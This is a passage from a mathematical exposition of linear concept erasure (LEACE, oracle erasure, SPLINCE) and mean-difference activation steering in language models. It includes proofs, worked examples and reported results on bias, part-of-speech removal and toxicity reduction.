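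No edit that equalises the means can be cheaper. Moving a class mean from μ_j to some point m costs at least the squared distance between them on average over the class, and a rigid shift costs no more than that. The weighted sum of these squared distances is smallest when m is the overall mean. EleutherAI obtains the same result by regressing X on Z, the reverse of what a probe does, and keeping the residual:

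X′ = X − Σ_XZΣ_ZZ⁺(Z − E[Z]).

Here Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the label indicators. This version also covers more than two classes.

In the running example, class 0 moves one unit to the right and class 1 one unit to the left, for a mean squared displacement of 1. The points keep their full within-class spread in both dimensions, whereas LEACE flattens them onto a line. The blog post warns that the label may be easier for a nonlinear model to extract after such an edit, because the edit depends on the label.

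The difference in cost between LEACE and oracle erasure is the price of not knowing the label. If Σ_w is the within-class covariance, averaged over the classes, this difference is

δᵀδ/(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ).

The denominator is the squared distance between the class means along the best probe, measured in within-class standard deviations. In the running example, the means are 2 standard deviations apart, so the denominator is 4 and the difference is 4/4 = 1. When a linear probe separates the classes well, LEACE can recover most of the information available to the oracle.

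*LEACE* gives an example of the limiting case, in which the features determine the label exactly. Let X₁ and a label Z be independent, each equal to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. Mean projection sets X₂ to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, a mean squared change of 1. Oracle erasure makes the same edit by subtracting Z from X₂. LEACE can match it without seeing the label because Z = X₂ − X₁.

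### When the choice of eraser matters

Mean projection and LEACE delete the same direction. In the running example, mean projection gives (1, x₂) and LEACE gives (1 + x₂, x₂), so both leave only the information in x₂. A linear classifier retrained on either version can compute the same scores by using different weights and a different constant. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove more generally that erasers with the same null space lead to identical predictions after the final linear layer is refitted without regularisation.

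The choice does matter under regularisation, which penalises large weights. To produce the score x₂ from (1, x₂), a classifier needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1. From (1 + x₂, x₂), it can use two weights of ½, whose squares sum to ½. The choice matters much more when the rest of the network isn't retrained, because the later layers still use weights trained on the unedited vectors. An edit that moves the vectors less should then do less damage.

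Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on gender in the Bios biographies, using BERT's last-layer vector for the opening marker. After LEACE deleted one dimension, logistic probes predicted gender no better than chance. Iterative nullspace projection never lowered the probes' accuracy to chance. The adversarially trained projection of Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues came close, but took about a hundred times as long to compute as LEACE.

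A linear occupation classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, while the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. These results apparently come from a classifier trained before the edit, since the paper reports a refit separately. Refitting raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but also raised the gap to 0.158, reversing most of the improvement in fairness.

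The rebound is consistent with the theorem, because equal overall means usually require unequal means within occupations, which a refitted classifier can use. If the edit had given men and women the same mean within every occupation, their overall means would normally still differ, because more of the women are nurses, more of the men are surgeons, and the two occupations have different average representations. Mean projection would not have avoided the rebound, since the result of Holstege and colleagues implies that an unregularised refit would have made the same predictions.

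### Part of speech in BERT

The comparison is sharper in language models because the later layers stay fixed in these experiments. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags, editing one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, matching the k − 1 rule. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

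The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. LEACE barely affected word prediction before layer 8 and hurt it most at layer 11, while the iterative method had its largest effect at layer 6. The LEACE result is more believable because its edit was much smaller.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared three erasers on dependency labels and on fine and coarse part-of-speech tags. In their run, the iterative method used 779 projections to remove dependency labels from a 768-dimensional space. BERT's word-prediction accuracy (in percent) was as follows:

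| Erased property | Classes | No edit | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 94.1 | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 94.1 | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Accuracy was between 93.7 and 94.1 percent after removing as many random directions as mean projection or LEACE removes, so the drops from these two methods depend on which directions they remove. For the iterative method, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones on two of the three properties.

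Probes recovered each property about equally badly after mean projection and after LEACE, with accuracies within two percentage points, but word prediction was 3 to 7 points better after LEACE. Both methods delete the same subspace, so this difference comes from how they treat what remains. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues regard the methods as comparable and recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute. That is reasonable for a quick check, but mean projection will give a larger estimate if the drop in word prediction accuracy is meant to measure how much BERT relies on a property.

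### Erasing at every layer

After an edit at one layer, later layers may recompute the concept from information that the linear edit missed. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed *concept scrubbing*, which applies an eraser at every layer. They fit an eraser at the first layer, edit the vectors, pass them to the next layer, and fit the next eraser to the vectors that result. They work in this order because each edit changes the vectors that reach later layers, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model would equalise the wrong means.

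They used it to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia language models, with about 4.2 million tokens (words or word fragments) for fitting and as many for evaluation. A tagging program supplied the labels. The table shows each model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column shows the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone.

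| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE and full-rank SAL both satisfy the null-space condition at every layer, but in LLaMA 7B the loss rises by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 with SAL. After SAL, the model predicts text worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Someone who ran only SAL would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on part of speech.

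The oblique projection accounts for only part of the difference. The version of SAL in this experiment also lacked the added vector b, so it shifted the overall mean. This shift was avoidable, and the later layers were not trained to handle it.

The increase with LEACE doesn't cleanly measure reliance on part of speech either. Belrose and colleagues take it as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and the random-direction control supports them. But LEACE leaves both Pythia models in the table predicting worse than token frequencies alone, and a model that had lost only its grammatical categories should still be able to use those frequencies. Some of the damage must therefore go beyond part of speech, even though LEACE makes the smallest affine edit at each layer. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

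### Preserving the task label

A small edit can still change the features that matter for a particular task. Holstege and colleagues address this with SPLINCE, short for simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation. If Y is the task label, such as occupation, and Σ_XY its cross-covariance with X, then SPLINCE is the cheapest edit that satisfies

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

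The second condition restricts where P sends the remaining information, which LEACE chooses by minimizing the size of the edit. In whitened coordinates, the solution deletes the directions of WΣ_XZ and leaves unchanged those of WΣ_XY and everything perpendicular to both.

Suppose that in the running example the covariance of X with a task label is proportional to (1,2). LEACE changes this to (2,2), and mean projection changes it to (0,2). Preserving the covariance requires 2a = 1 and 2c = 2, so a = ½ and c = 1. SPLINCE therefore gives (1 + x₂/2, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2.25, slightly more than LEACE's.

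All three edits have the same null space, so a linear classifier refitted without regularisation would make the same predictions whichever edit is used. SPLINCE can help only when the final layer is refitted with regularisation or left unchanged. If the concept and the task covary with X along the same direction, no edit can satisfy both conditions, because P would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

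One response is to reduce the overlap between the unwanted concept and the task before erasing. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* trains a transformation of the representations to do this, then applies existing erasers to the result. This raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, by an average of 21.89 points at a similar level of leakage. The gain came from changing the representation. Choosing a different eraser with the same null space could not have produced it for a refitted classifier.

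### Concepts that span every dimension

If the columns of Σ_XZ span the whole space, only the zero matrix satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0, so LEACE replaces every representation with the overall mean. This is unlikely with ordinary classes, since spanning BERT's 768 dimensions would take at least 769 classes. It happens much more easily when the concept is itself a vector of numbers, a case LEACE covers for squared error.

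*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case. To find what a medical model learns from raw data beyond the features doctors already use, it treats those features as the concept to erase. In its example, the raw representation has four independent factors. The doctors' view contains the first exactly and noisy versions of the others, with a correlation of 0.7 for the second and 0.3 for each of the last two. The cross-covariance matrix is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, so it has full rank and LEACE deletes everything, including the last two factors, which the doctors' view barely captures.

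The same example shows how much access to the concept during editing helps an eraser. The regression form of oracle erasure uses the doctors' features to make the best linear prediction of the raw representation, then subtracts that prediction from the representation. This also removes all covariance with those features, but a linear predictor can still recover 91 percent of the variance of each weakly shared factor and 51 percent of the variance of the second factor.

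Tello Ayala and colleagues want to remove the second factor completely and keep the last two, so they give up the null-space condition. Their method removes only directions whose correlation with the doctors' view exceeds a threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, it deletes the first two factors and keeps the last two intact, but those two remain correlated with the features it was meant to remove.

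## Steering as moving one class mean onto another

Oracle erasure moves every class mean to the overall mean, while steering moves only the mean of the source class (such as toxic text) to the mean of the target class (such as harmless text).

Singh and colleagues look for the affine edit that does this with the least change. Let class 0 be the source and class 1 the target. The edit s replaces x with Wx + b if x belongs to class 0, and leaves x unchanged if it belongs to class 1. The task is to choose W and b to

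minimise E‖s(X) − X‖², subject to Wμ_0 + b = μ_1.

The solution is W = I (the identity matrix) and b = μ_1 − μ_0, so the best edit adds the mean difference δ to every source representation.

### The Lagrangian proof

Class 1 contributes nothing to the cost, so in this proof all averages are over class 0. Write D = WX + b − X for the displacement of an input. The Lagrangian combines the cost with the constraint, using a vector of multipliers λ:

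½E‖D‖² + λᵀ(μ_1 − Wμ_0 − b).

Setting its derivatives with respect to b and W to zero gives

E[D] = λ and E[DXᵀ] = λμ_0ᵀ.

The constraint fixes the average displacement at μ_1 − μ_0, so λ = δ. Together, the two equations mean that D has zero covariance with X. Since D = (W − I)X + b, that covariance is (W − I)Σ_0, where Σ_0 is the covariance matrix of class 0. If Σ_0 is invertible, W must be I.

The problem is convex because D is linear in W and b and squared length is a convex function, so this stationary point is a global minimum. One line of the published convexity argument bounds the squared length of a sum by the sum of the squared lengths. That bound does not hold in general, but the conclusion is correct.

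Σ_0 is not invertible if the class has too few examples, say 300 sentences for 768 coordinates. W can then be I + M for any matrix M with MΣ_0 = 0. (The published formula for M has two factors in the wrong order.) All these solutions add exactly δ to the examples used for fitting, because M maps their deviations from μ_0 to zero. They can differ on new inputs that vary in directions missing from the sample. Choosing M = 0 avoids arbitrary changes to those inputs.

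### A shorter proof that covers all maps

The same result follows from splitting a mean square into a squared mean and a variance. Let T be any map for the source class, nonlinear or even random, whose output has mean μ_1. The displacement D = T(X) − X then has mean δ, and

E‖D‖² = ‖δ‖² + E‖D − δ‖².

The first term is the same for every such map, and the second is zero only if D = δ for essentially every input. Adding δ is therefore the unique smallest edit among all maps that match the means, including any that a neural network could learn. This holds for any Σ_0.

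This is a familiar fact in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another at minimum transport cost. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) uses the same decomposition to calculate transport costs between normal distributions, and *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) shows that between two shifted copies of a distribution, only the difference in means contributes to the cost. If the target has a different shape, matching the whole distribution has a higher transport cost than matching only the mean. For normal distributions, *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives the squared cost as ‖δ‖² plus a term that depends only on the covariances. In the running example, both classes have the same covariance, so if they are normally distributed, steering makes their distributions identical.

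The translation is right only on average. Suppose we have pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, and that half the differences between their representations are (2,3) and half are (2,−3). The mean difference is (2,0), which misses every individual difference by 3. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network that generates particle-physics data, also warns that the responses of single pairs can be large yet cancel in the mean. Of all constant shifts, δ has the smallest mean squared error, which equals the variance of the individual differences.

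Many steering methods had this form before anyone proved it optimal. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) writes eight earlier methods as maps from each activation a to ωa + β. In six of them ω = 1, so the method only adds β. The paper describes most existing methods as equivalent to moving the mean, which is a slight overstatement, since only two of the eight add the exact difference between the class means. The others use, for example, the difference between two single prompts or a direction from a classifier.

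These methods usually multiply the added vector by a strength λ, which the user tunes. The source mean then moves to μ_0 + λδ, leaving a gap of (1 − λ)δ between the class means. Only λ = 1 gives linear guardedness. With λ = 2, the source mean is as far from the target mean as it was originally, but on the opposite side, so in the running example a linear probe could separate the classes as well as it could before steering.

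### One family of edits for erasure and steering

Oracle erasure and steering both move each class as a block. Pick any point m and replace x with

x + m − μ_z,

where z is the class of x. Every class mean is now m, so the representation linearly guards the label. The average cost is

Σ_z p_z‖μ_z − μ‖² + ‖m − μ‖².

The first term is the cost of oracle erasure, for which m = μ. The second is the price of putting the common mean anywhere else. Steering chooses m = μ_1, so class 1 does not move and class 0 moves by δ. In the running example:

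| Common mean m | Shift of class 0 | Shift of class 1 | Edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the overall mean | (1,0) | (−1,0) | 1 |
| (2,0), the mean of class 1 | (2,0) | (0,0) | 2 |
| (0,0), the mean of class 0 | (0,0) | (−2,0) | 2 |
| (1,3) | (1,3) | (−1,3) | 10 |

Steering to class 1 moves half of the inputs by a distance of 2. The squared distance is 4 for that half and 0 for the other, so the average is 2.

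The first three choices of m lie on what *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the difference-of-means line, which passes through the overall mean in the direction of δ. The last choice lies off this line, and its extra displacement of 3 in the second coordinate does not bring the classes closer together.

When the classes differ in size, the comparison depends on p, the target class's share of the inputs. The mean squared change to the representations is p(1 − p)‖δ‖² for oracle erasure and (1 − p)‖δ‖² for steering, which is 1/p times as large. If 1 percent of texts are toxic, steering them towards the harmless mean produces a change about 1 percent larger than erasing toxicity does. Steering the harmless texts towards the toxic mean would produce a change 100 times as large as erasure does.

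Some steering methods do not make the class means equal. Gaintseva and colleagues consider *switching*, which subtracts twice a representation's component along the mean difference. If the data have mean zero and identity covariance, and the direction has length 1, subtracting the component once is the same as LEACE. Subtracting it twice reverses the sign of the component's covariance with the label. This swaps the two class means, so a linear probe can still recover the label if its predictions are reversed.

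### A constant vector between them

The steered representation of every input equals its erased representation plus μ_1 − μ. In the running example, this difference is (1,0), so along the first coordinate steering moves class 0 by 2, where erasure moves it by 1, and leaves class 1 in place, where erasure moves it by −1.

The shift μ_1 − μ between the erased and steered data does not help a retrained linear probe. If a probe has weights w and constant b on the erased data, a probe with the same weights and constant b − wᵀ(μ_1 − μ) gives the same scores on the steered data. This still holds under regularisation that penalises only the weights. It also holds for nonlinear networks that begin with an affine layer, because the layer's constants can absorb the shift.

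Singh and colleagues got results close to this prediction on the Bios biographies, although they compared mean matching with LEACE instead of oracle erasure and had to predict the labels. With GPT-2's representations, a retrained occupation classifier was 67.0 percent accurate after either edit, and the gaps in true positive rate were 0.094 and 0.093.

Steering shares the main danger of oracle erasure, which is that it can make the class easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. Suppose a representation has a single coordinate with whole-number values in both classes, and class 1's mean is 0.3 higher. Adding 0.3 to class 0 equalises the means, but every value in class 0 is no longer a whole number. A nonlinear classifier could then identify the class perfectly from the fractional part, even if the classes overlapped heavily before. EleutherAI reports preliminary experiments in which deep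 networks trained from scratch on oracle-erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Adding the same vector to every input cannot remove such traces, so steered data can contain them too.

EleutherAI suspects that oracle erasure is most useful inside a frozen model, which can't adapt to these traces. But a frozen model also can't adjust its constants, so the position of the common mean matters.

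Suppose the later layers classify an input as class 1 whenever the score x₁ − 1 − x₂ is positive, which is the best linear rule in the running example. If the classes are normally distributed, the score is positive for 16 percent of class 0 and 84 percent of class 1. After oracle erasure, the average score is 0 in both classes, and the network classifies half of each as class 1. After steering, the average is 1 in both, and the network classifies 84 percent of each as class 1.

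If class 1 is harmless text, erasure makes the network treat more toxic text as harmless, but also more harmless text as toxic. Singh and colleagues warn against erasing toxicity for this reason. Steering avoids the problem by leaving the representations of harmless text unchanged.

The shift works well in this example because the classes have the same spread, so the shifted source fits inside the region that the target already occupies. Suppose instead that the standard deviation along δ is 3 in the source and 1 in the target. A source point 2 standard deviations above its mean would then land 6 target standard deviations above the target mean. Rodríguez and colleagues found that individual activations in the language model Gemma2-2B have different standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences. They warn that a constant shift can move activations outside the range that occurred in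 training and affect the model's behaviour in unwanted ways.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) chooses a separate strength for each input. It uses the largest strength that keeps the steered point within a set distance of the target class, where the distance takes the target's covariance into account. This keeps individual points in range but no longer guarantees equal means, because the shift varies between inputs and the source mean need not land on μ_1.

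### Erasing first and then adding the target

Because the vector is constant, we can also steer in two steps, by erasing the concept and then adding μ_1 − μ. Simai and colleagues do something similar with a nonlinear model. An encoder turns x into a representation that should be independent of the concept, and a decoder rebuilds x from that representation and the concept label. To steer, they give the decoder the target's label instead of the true one.

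They say that no earlier erasure method can steer. This is too strong, because with oracle erasure, adding one vector is enough to steer. Their method is more general because it lets the concept change a representation in ways other than a shift. They assume that a representation x equals f(u, z), where z is the concept, u is everything else and is independent of z, and x determines both. They prove that if the encoder's output is independent of the concept and the decoder reconstructs x perfectly, steering gives exactly f(u, 1). Training only approximates these two conditions.

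The mean shift gives the same result in the special case x = u + zδ, where adding δ to a source representation produces exactly the vector that the input would have had in the target class. If the concept also changes the spread of the representations, or affects different inputs differently, the mean shift is still the smallest change that equalises the means, but it does not give the exact counterfactual.

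### Choosing a direction when the model's readout is unknown

The least-squares proof shows that adding δ is the smallest change that matches the means, but not that δ is a good direction for changing a model's behaviour. EleutherAI gives a separate argument for steering with δ in a blog post that preceded the one on oracle erasure.

Suppose the later layers use a linear score

η(x) = βᵀx + α

to decide how far an input shows the concept. Call this score the model's *readout*. Adding a vector u of length 1 changes the readout by βᵀu, so if we knew β, the most effective direction would be β itself. Usually we don't. A probe gives an estimate, but its labels may contain mistakes, or the model may use a concept that is only correlated with the one we labelled. For instance, labels for truth may reflect human misconceptions.

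EleutherAI therefore assumes only that the readout predicts the labels better than the best constant does. The loss must be convex, and as the score increases, it must never rise for class 1 or fall for class 0. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. The argument has three steps.

The first is that every such readout has βᵀδ > 0, meaning that its average score is higher in class 1 than in class 0. Suppose instead that the class 1 average were lower or equal. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each input's score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average then cannot lower the class 1 scores or raise the class 0 scores, so the loss again cannot increase. The result is a constant predictor with a loss no higher than the readout's, so the readout could not have beaten the best constant.

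The second step is the converse: if βᵀδ > 0, some readout with weights cβ, where c is positive, beats the best constant. Start from the best constant α* and increase c from zero. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the expected loss at c = 0 is

−p(1 − p)βᵀδ,

where p is the share of class 1. This is negative, so a small positive c lowers the loss.

EleutherAI states this converse for every convex loss that never increases as the prediction moves toward the correct class, including the hinge loss, and the last line of its proof drops the factor in front of βᵀδ. This is too broad, because in the earlier hinge-loss example, where 90 percent of inputs belonged to class A, the means differed but no linear predictor beat the constant. The hinge loss has a corner at the best constant there, so the derivative the proof relies on does not exist. The step is valid for cross-entropy.

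The third step compares directions. If u points along δ, βᵀu is positive for every readout that meets the assumption. Suppose that u has a component v perpendicular to δ, and consider weights

β = δ − tv.

Since v is perpendicular to δ, βᵀδ = ‖δ‖² > 0, so some positive multiple of β meets the assumption. But βᵀu = δᵀu − t‖v‖², which is negative once t is large enough. The direction of the mean difference δ is therefore the only one in which an edit never pushes a readout that meets the assumption the wrong way.

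In the running example, the best probe has direction (1,−1). If the model's readout is x₁ + 2x₂, steering by adding (1,−1) changes the readout by 1 − 2 = −1. This moves it away from class 1, where its average is higher than in class 0. Adding (1,0) instead changes the readout by +1.

### How much the worst-case guarantee is worth

EleutherAI correctly presents δ as the direction that maximises the lowest possible effect, but that maximum is zero. A unit step along δ always has a positive effect, but the effect can be arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the readout. If a readout has a lower loss than the best constant, so does any weighted average of the two, because the loss is convex. Giving the readout a weight of 0.001 shrinks β by a factor of 1,000, and smaller weights shrink it further. For every other direction, the lowest possible effect is negative.

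Fixing the length of β doesn't help, because β can also be nearly perpendicular to δ. Take the readout 0.01x₁ + x₂ in the running example. Its average is 0.02 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, so some rescaled version meets the assumption. Steering by the full mean difference raises the readout by 0.02, which has the right sign but would be hard to notice against a standard deviation of about 1.01 within each class.

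We can say more if the readout is close to the best linear probe. *Fisher's criterion* looks for the direction that separates the class means while keeping the spread within each class small, and its solution is the direction of Σ_w⁻¹δ, where Σ_w is the within-class covariance. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that this direction and the mean difference are strongly correlated unless the spread is far greater in some directions than in others. Kantorovich's inequality makes this precise: if κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_w, the cosine of the angle between them is at least

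2√κ/(1 + κ).

This cosine also equals the effect of a unit step along δ divided by the largest effect any unit step could have. In the running example, κ is about 6.9, the bound is 0.67 and the actual cosine is 0.71. If κ were 10,000, the bound would be only 0.02.

A complete mean shift makes the source's average score equal to the target's under every linear readout. For every β, adding δ changes the score by βᵀδ, which is exactly the difference between the two classes' average scores. No other constant shift does this, because a vector t with βᵀt = βᵀδ for every β must equal δ. This equality of average scores is the condition of equal expected scores again, and it is a better reason to steer by the mean difference than the guarantee about signs.

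Both arguments concern average scores, but a model may respond to a threshold. If the rare value in the earlier threshold example changes from −9 to −11 in class A and from +9 to +11 in class B, a model that treats positive values as A is still right 90 percent of the time. But the mean is now −0.2 in class A and +0.2 in class B, so steering B towards A subtracts 0.4. This moves the common value in class B from −1 to −1.4, further from the threshold it would need to cross. The example doesn't contradict the first step of the proof, because the coordinate has a higher cross-entropy than a constant score despite its accuracy. But it shows that a highly accurate readout can fail to meet an assumption that sounds very weak.

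The readout of a real network is also not linear over long distances. The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* derives a radius within which the quadratic and cubic corrections to a direction's effect stay small compared with the linear term. According to the post, the range in which pushing harder produces more of the concept is smaller than steering researchers often acknowledge. The worst-case argument describes the effect of a small step along δ, but matching the means requires a step of length ‖δ‖. If that length exceeds the radius, the effect may not even have the sign that the linear calculation predicts.

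## Steering when the class of an input is unknown

The optimal steering edit adds δ to inputs of the source class and leaves inputs of the target class unchanged, so applying it requires knowing the class of every input. A labelled dataset provides the classes, but for every token it writes, a deployed chatbot computes new vectors that nobody has labelled as toxic or harmless.

### Adding one vector to every input

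When the class of an input is unknown, the usual approach is to steer every input. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes additive steering as adding a vector to the activations of each token during generation. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, criticise earlier methods for treating every input as if it came from the source class.

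If we add a vector v to every input, the class means become μ_0 + v and μ_1 + v. Their difference is still δ, whatever v is. Equivalently,

Cov(X + v, Z) = Cov(X, Z).

Adding the same vector to every point leaves the label exactly as easy to predict as before, because a retrained probe can adjust its constant term to offset the shift. In the running example, adding δ = (2,0) to every point moves the class means from (0,0) and (2,0) to (2,0) and (4,0), so they still differ by (2,0).

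Some methods scale the steering vector separately for each token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the strength in proportion to the length of the token's activation. The gap between the class means then changes only if activations are longer on average in one class than in the other, and even then it may not close.

A uniform shift can still alter a model's behaviour, because a frozen network can't adjust its constants to compensate. Suppose again that the later layers classify an input as class 1 when x₁ − 1 − x₂ is positive. Adding δ to every input raises the share of class 0 classified as class 1 from 16 to 84 percent, just as steering with labels does. But it also moves class 1, which was already where we wanted it, and raises the share of class 1 classified as class 1 from 84 to 99.9 percent. The edit cost is 4, compared with 2 for steering only the source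 class. If class 1 is harmless text, the shift moves it away from the region where harmless text normally lies.

### Deciding which inputs to edit

Suppose we add h(x)δ instead, where the strength h(x) can depend on the input. Write h̄_0 and h̄_1 for the average strength in each class. After the edit, the difference between the class means is

(1 − h̄_0 + h̄_1)δ.

The class means match if and only if the average steering strength is higher by 1 in the source class than in the target class. Known labels meet this condition, since the average is 1 in the source class and 0 in the target class. A uniform shift has the same average strength in both classes, so the whole gap between the means remains.

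If a classifier chooses which inputs to edit, the fraction of the gap between the class means that remains is the share of source inputs it misses plus the share of target inputs it selects by mistake. Singh and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict gender from representations of the Bios biographies, and they steered only the representations that it assigned to the source class. The network was 96.8 percent accurate on held-out biographies. If it misclassified men and women at the same rate, 6.4 percent of the gap remained.

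For toxicity they used a simpler rule, which edits a vector if it is closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. They report that this rule controlled generation better than trained classifiers did. In the running example, the rule selects points with x₁ below 1. If the classes are normally distributed, it selects 76 percent of class 0 and 24 percent of class 1, so 48 percent of the gap remains.

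A larger shift can compensate for these mistakes. If we multiply δ by λ, the remaining gap between the class means is (1 − λ(h̄_0 − h̄_1))δ, which is zero when λ = 1/(h̄_0 − h̄_1). For the nearest-mean rule in the running example, this λ is about 1.92. Both class means are then at about (2.92, 0), so the representation linearly guards the label, but the common mean is well past the target.

Singh and colleagues also compared selective editing with editing every vector. They used GPT-2 large to sample 25 short continuations of each non-toxic prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The table gives the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, the share of continuations that were toxic, and two perplexities, for which lower is better. The first is a larger model's perplexity on the generated text, which measures fluency, and the second is the edited model's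 perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Mean matching applied to | Worst-case toxicity | Toxic share | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Vectors nearer the toxic mean | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| All vectors | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |

Shifting every vector reduced toxicity more than shifting only those the rule selected, even though a uniform shift leaves the class means as far apart as before. A frozen model's output depends on where each vector ends up, and the uniform shift also moves vectors that the rule misses. The rule may miss many, because Singh and colleagues estimated the means from the last token of complete sentences but applied the rule at every step of generation. The uniform shift did little damage to ordinary text. Their second edit, which also matches covariances, raised perplexity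 on Wikipedia from 22.6 to 54.0 when applied to all vectors, but only to 24.2 under the selective rule.

The nearest-mean rule errs more often when the class means are close together relative to the spread along the line that joins them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured this separation on 36 datasets and found that it correlated with the average effect of steering with a constant vector and with the share of inputs that steering pushed the wrong way. When the classes overlap heavily, it is therefore hard both to pick out the inputs that need steering and to find a single shift that suits them.

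### Varying the strength or the direction

A classifier's yes-or-no decision discards its confidence. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use the confidence as the strength. They train a logistic probe h at each layer to separate toxic sentences from neutral ones, and replace a token's vector t with

(1 − h(t)) t + h(t) T(t),

where T is any steering edit. If T adds λδ, the token moves by h(t)λδ. They fit each probe to only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, using the average of a sentence's token vectors, because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic. To limit overfitting, they first reduce the averages to five principal components.

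They then compared the gate with a uniform shift and three other conditional methods. CAST intervenes either fully or not at all, depending on how similar the activation is to a reference direction. MERA scales the edit with the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation that depends on the input. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 percent and lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 3 percent. The table gives the resulting toxicity in percent.

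| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Vector added to every token | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Same vector with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The gate helps because it spares ordinary text, which allows stronger steering of toxic text within the same limits. But its advantage depends on the edit it controls. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues combined it with the probe-based method of Li and colleagues, toxicity in the larger Qwen model was 13.8 percent, higher than with CAST.

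The gate's output lies between 0 and 1, so the average steering strengths for the two classes can differ by 1 only if the probe is always right and completely confident. In practice, part of the gap between the class means therefore remains at λ = 1, and closing it requires a larger λ.

The rule in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has no such limit. It projects each activation onto the steering direction and leaves those already on the desired side of a probe's boundary unchanged. It moves the others in proportion to their distance from the boundary, so activations just short of it barely move and distant ones end up far past it.

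*IDEEA* (2026) varies the direction as well. It clusters the activations of each class, pairs the clusters of one class with those of the other, and gives each pair its own steering vector. One version of the method steers a new activation with the vector of its nearest cluster. Suppose each vector is the full difference between the means of a pair, and every source input gets the vector of its own cluster. The mean of each source cluster then moves to the mean of its partner, but the overall source mean generally differs from the target mean μ_1 if paired clusters hold different shares of their classes. For example, if 80 percent of toxic inputs are insults and 20 percent are threats, while the partner clusters each contain half of the harmless inputs, the steered mean will generally be closer than μ_1 to the mean of the insults' partner cluster.

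### Erasing with one map and then translating

We can also match the class means without a classifier or a threshold by applying the same affine map to every input. A map with matrix A turns the mean difference δ into Aδ, so the means match only if Aδ = 0, which is the null-space condition for erasure. Any affine edit that matches the means without using labels must therefore erase the concept, and we can only choose where to put the common mean.

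Among such maps that put the common mean at μ_1, LEACE followed by the addition of μ_1 − μ has the smallest mean squared displacement. The average displacement has to be μ_1 − μ, which contributes a fixed amount to this quantity, and LEACE minimises the rest. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, combine removal and addition in a single affine formula. The formula replaces an activation's component along the mean difference with that of a reference class mean, then adds a chosen multiple of the mean difference.

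LEACE followed by this translation also has the form x + h(x)δ, with

h(x) = P(Z=0) − δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This strength is a linear probe's score with its sign reversed and a constant added. It averages exactly 1 in class 0 and 0 in class 1, even if the probe misclassifies many inputs. Individual strengths can be above 1 or below 0, but the errors average to zero within each class.

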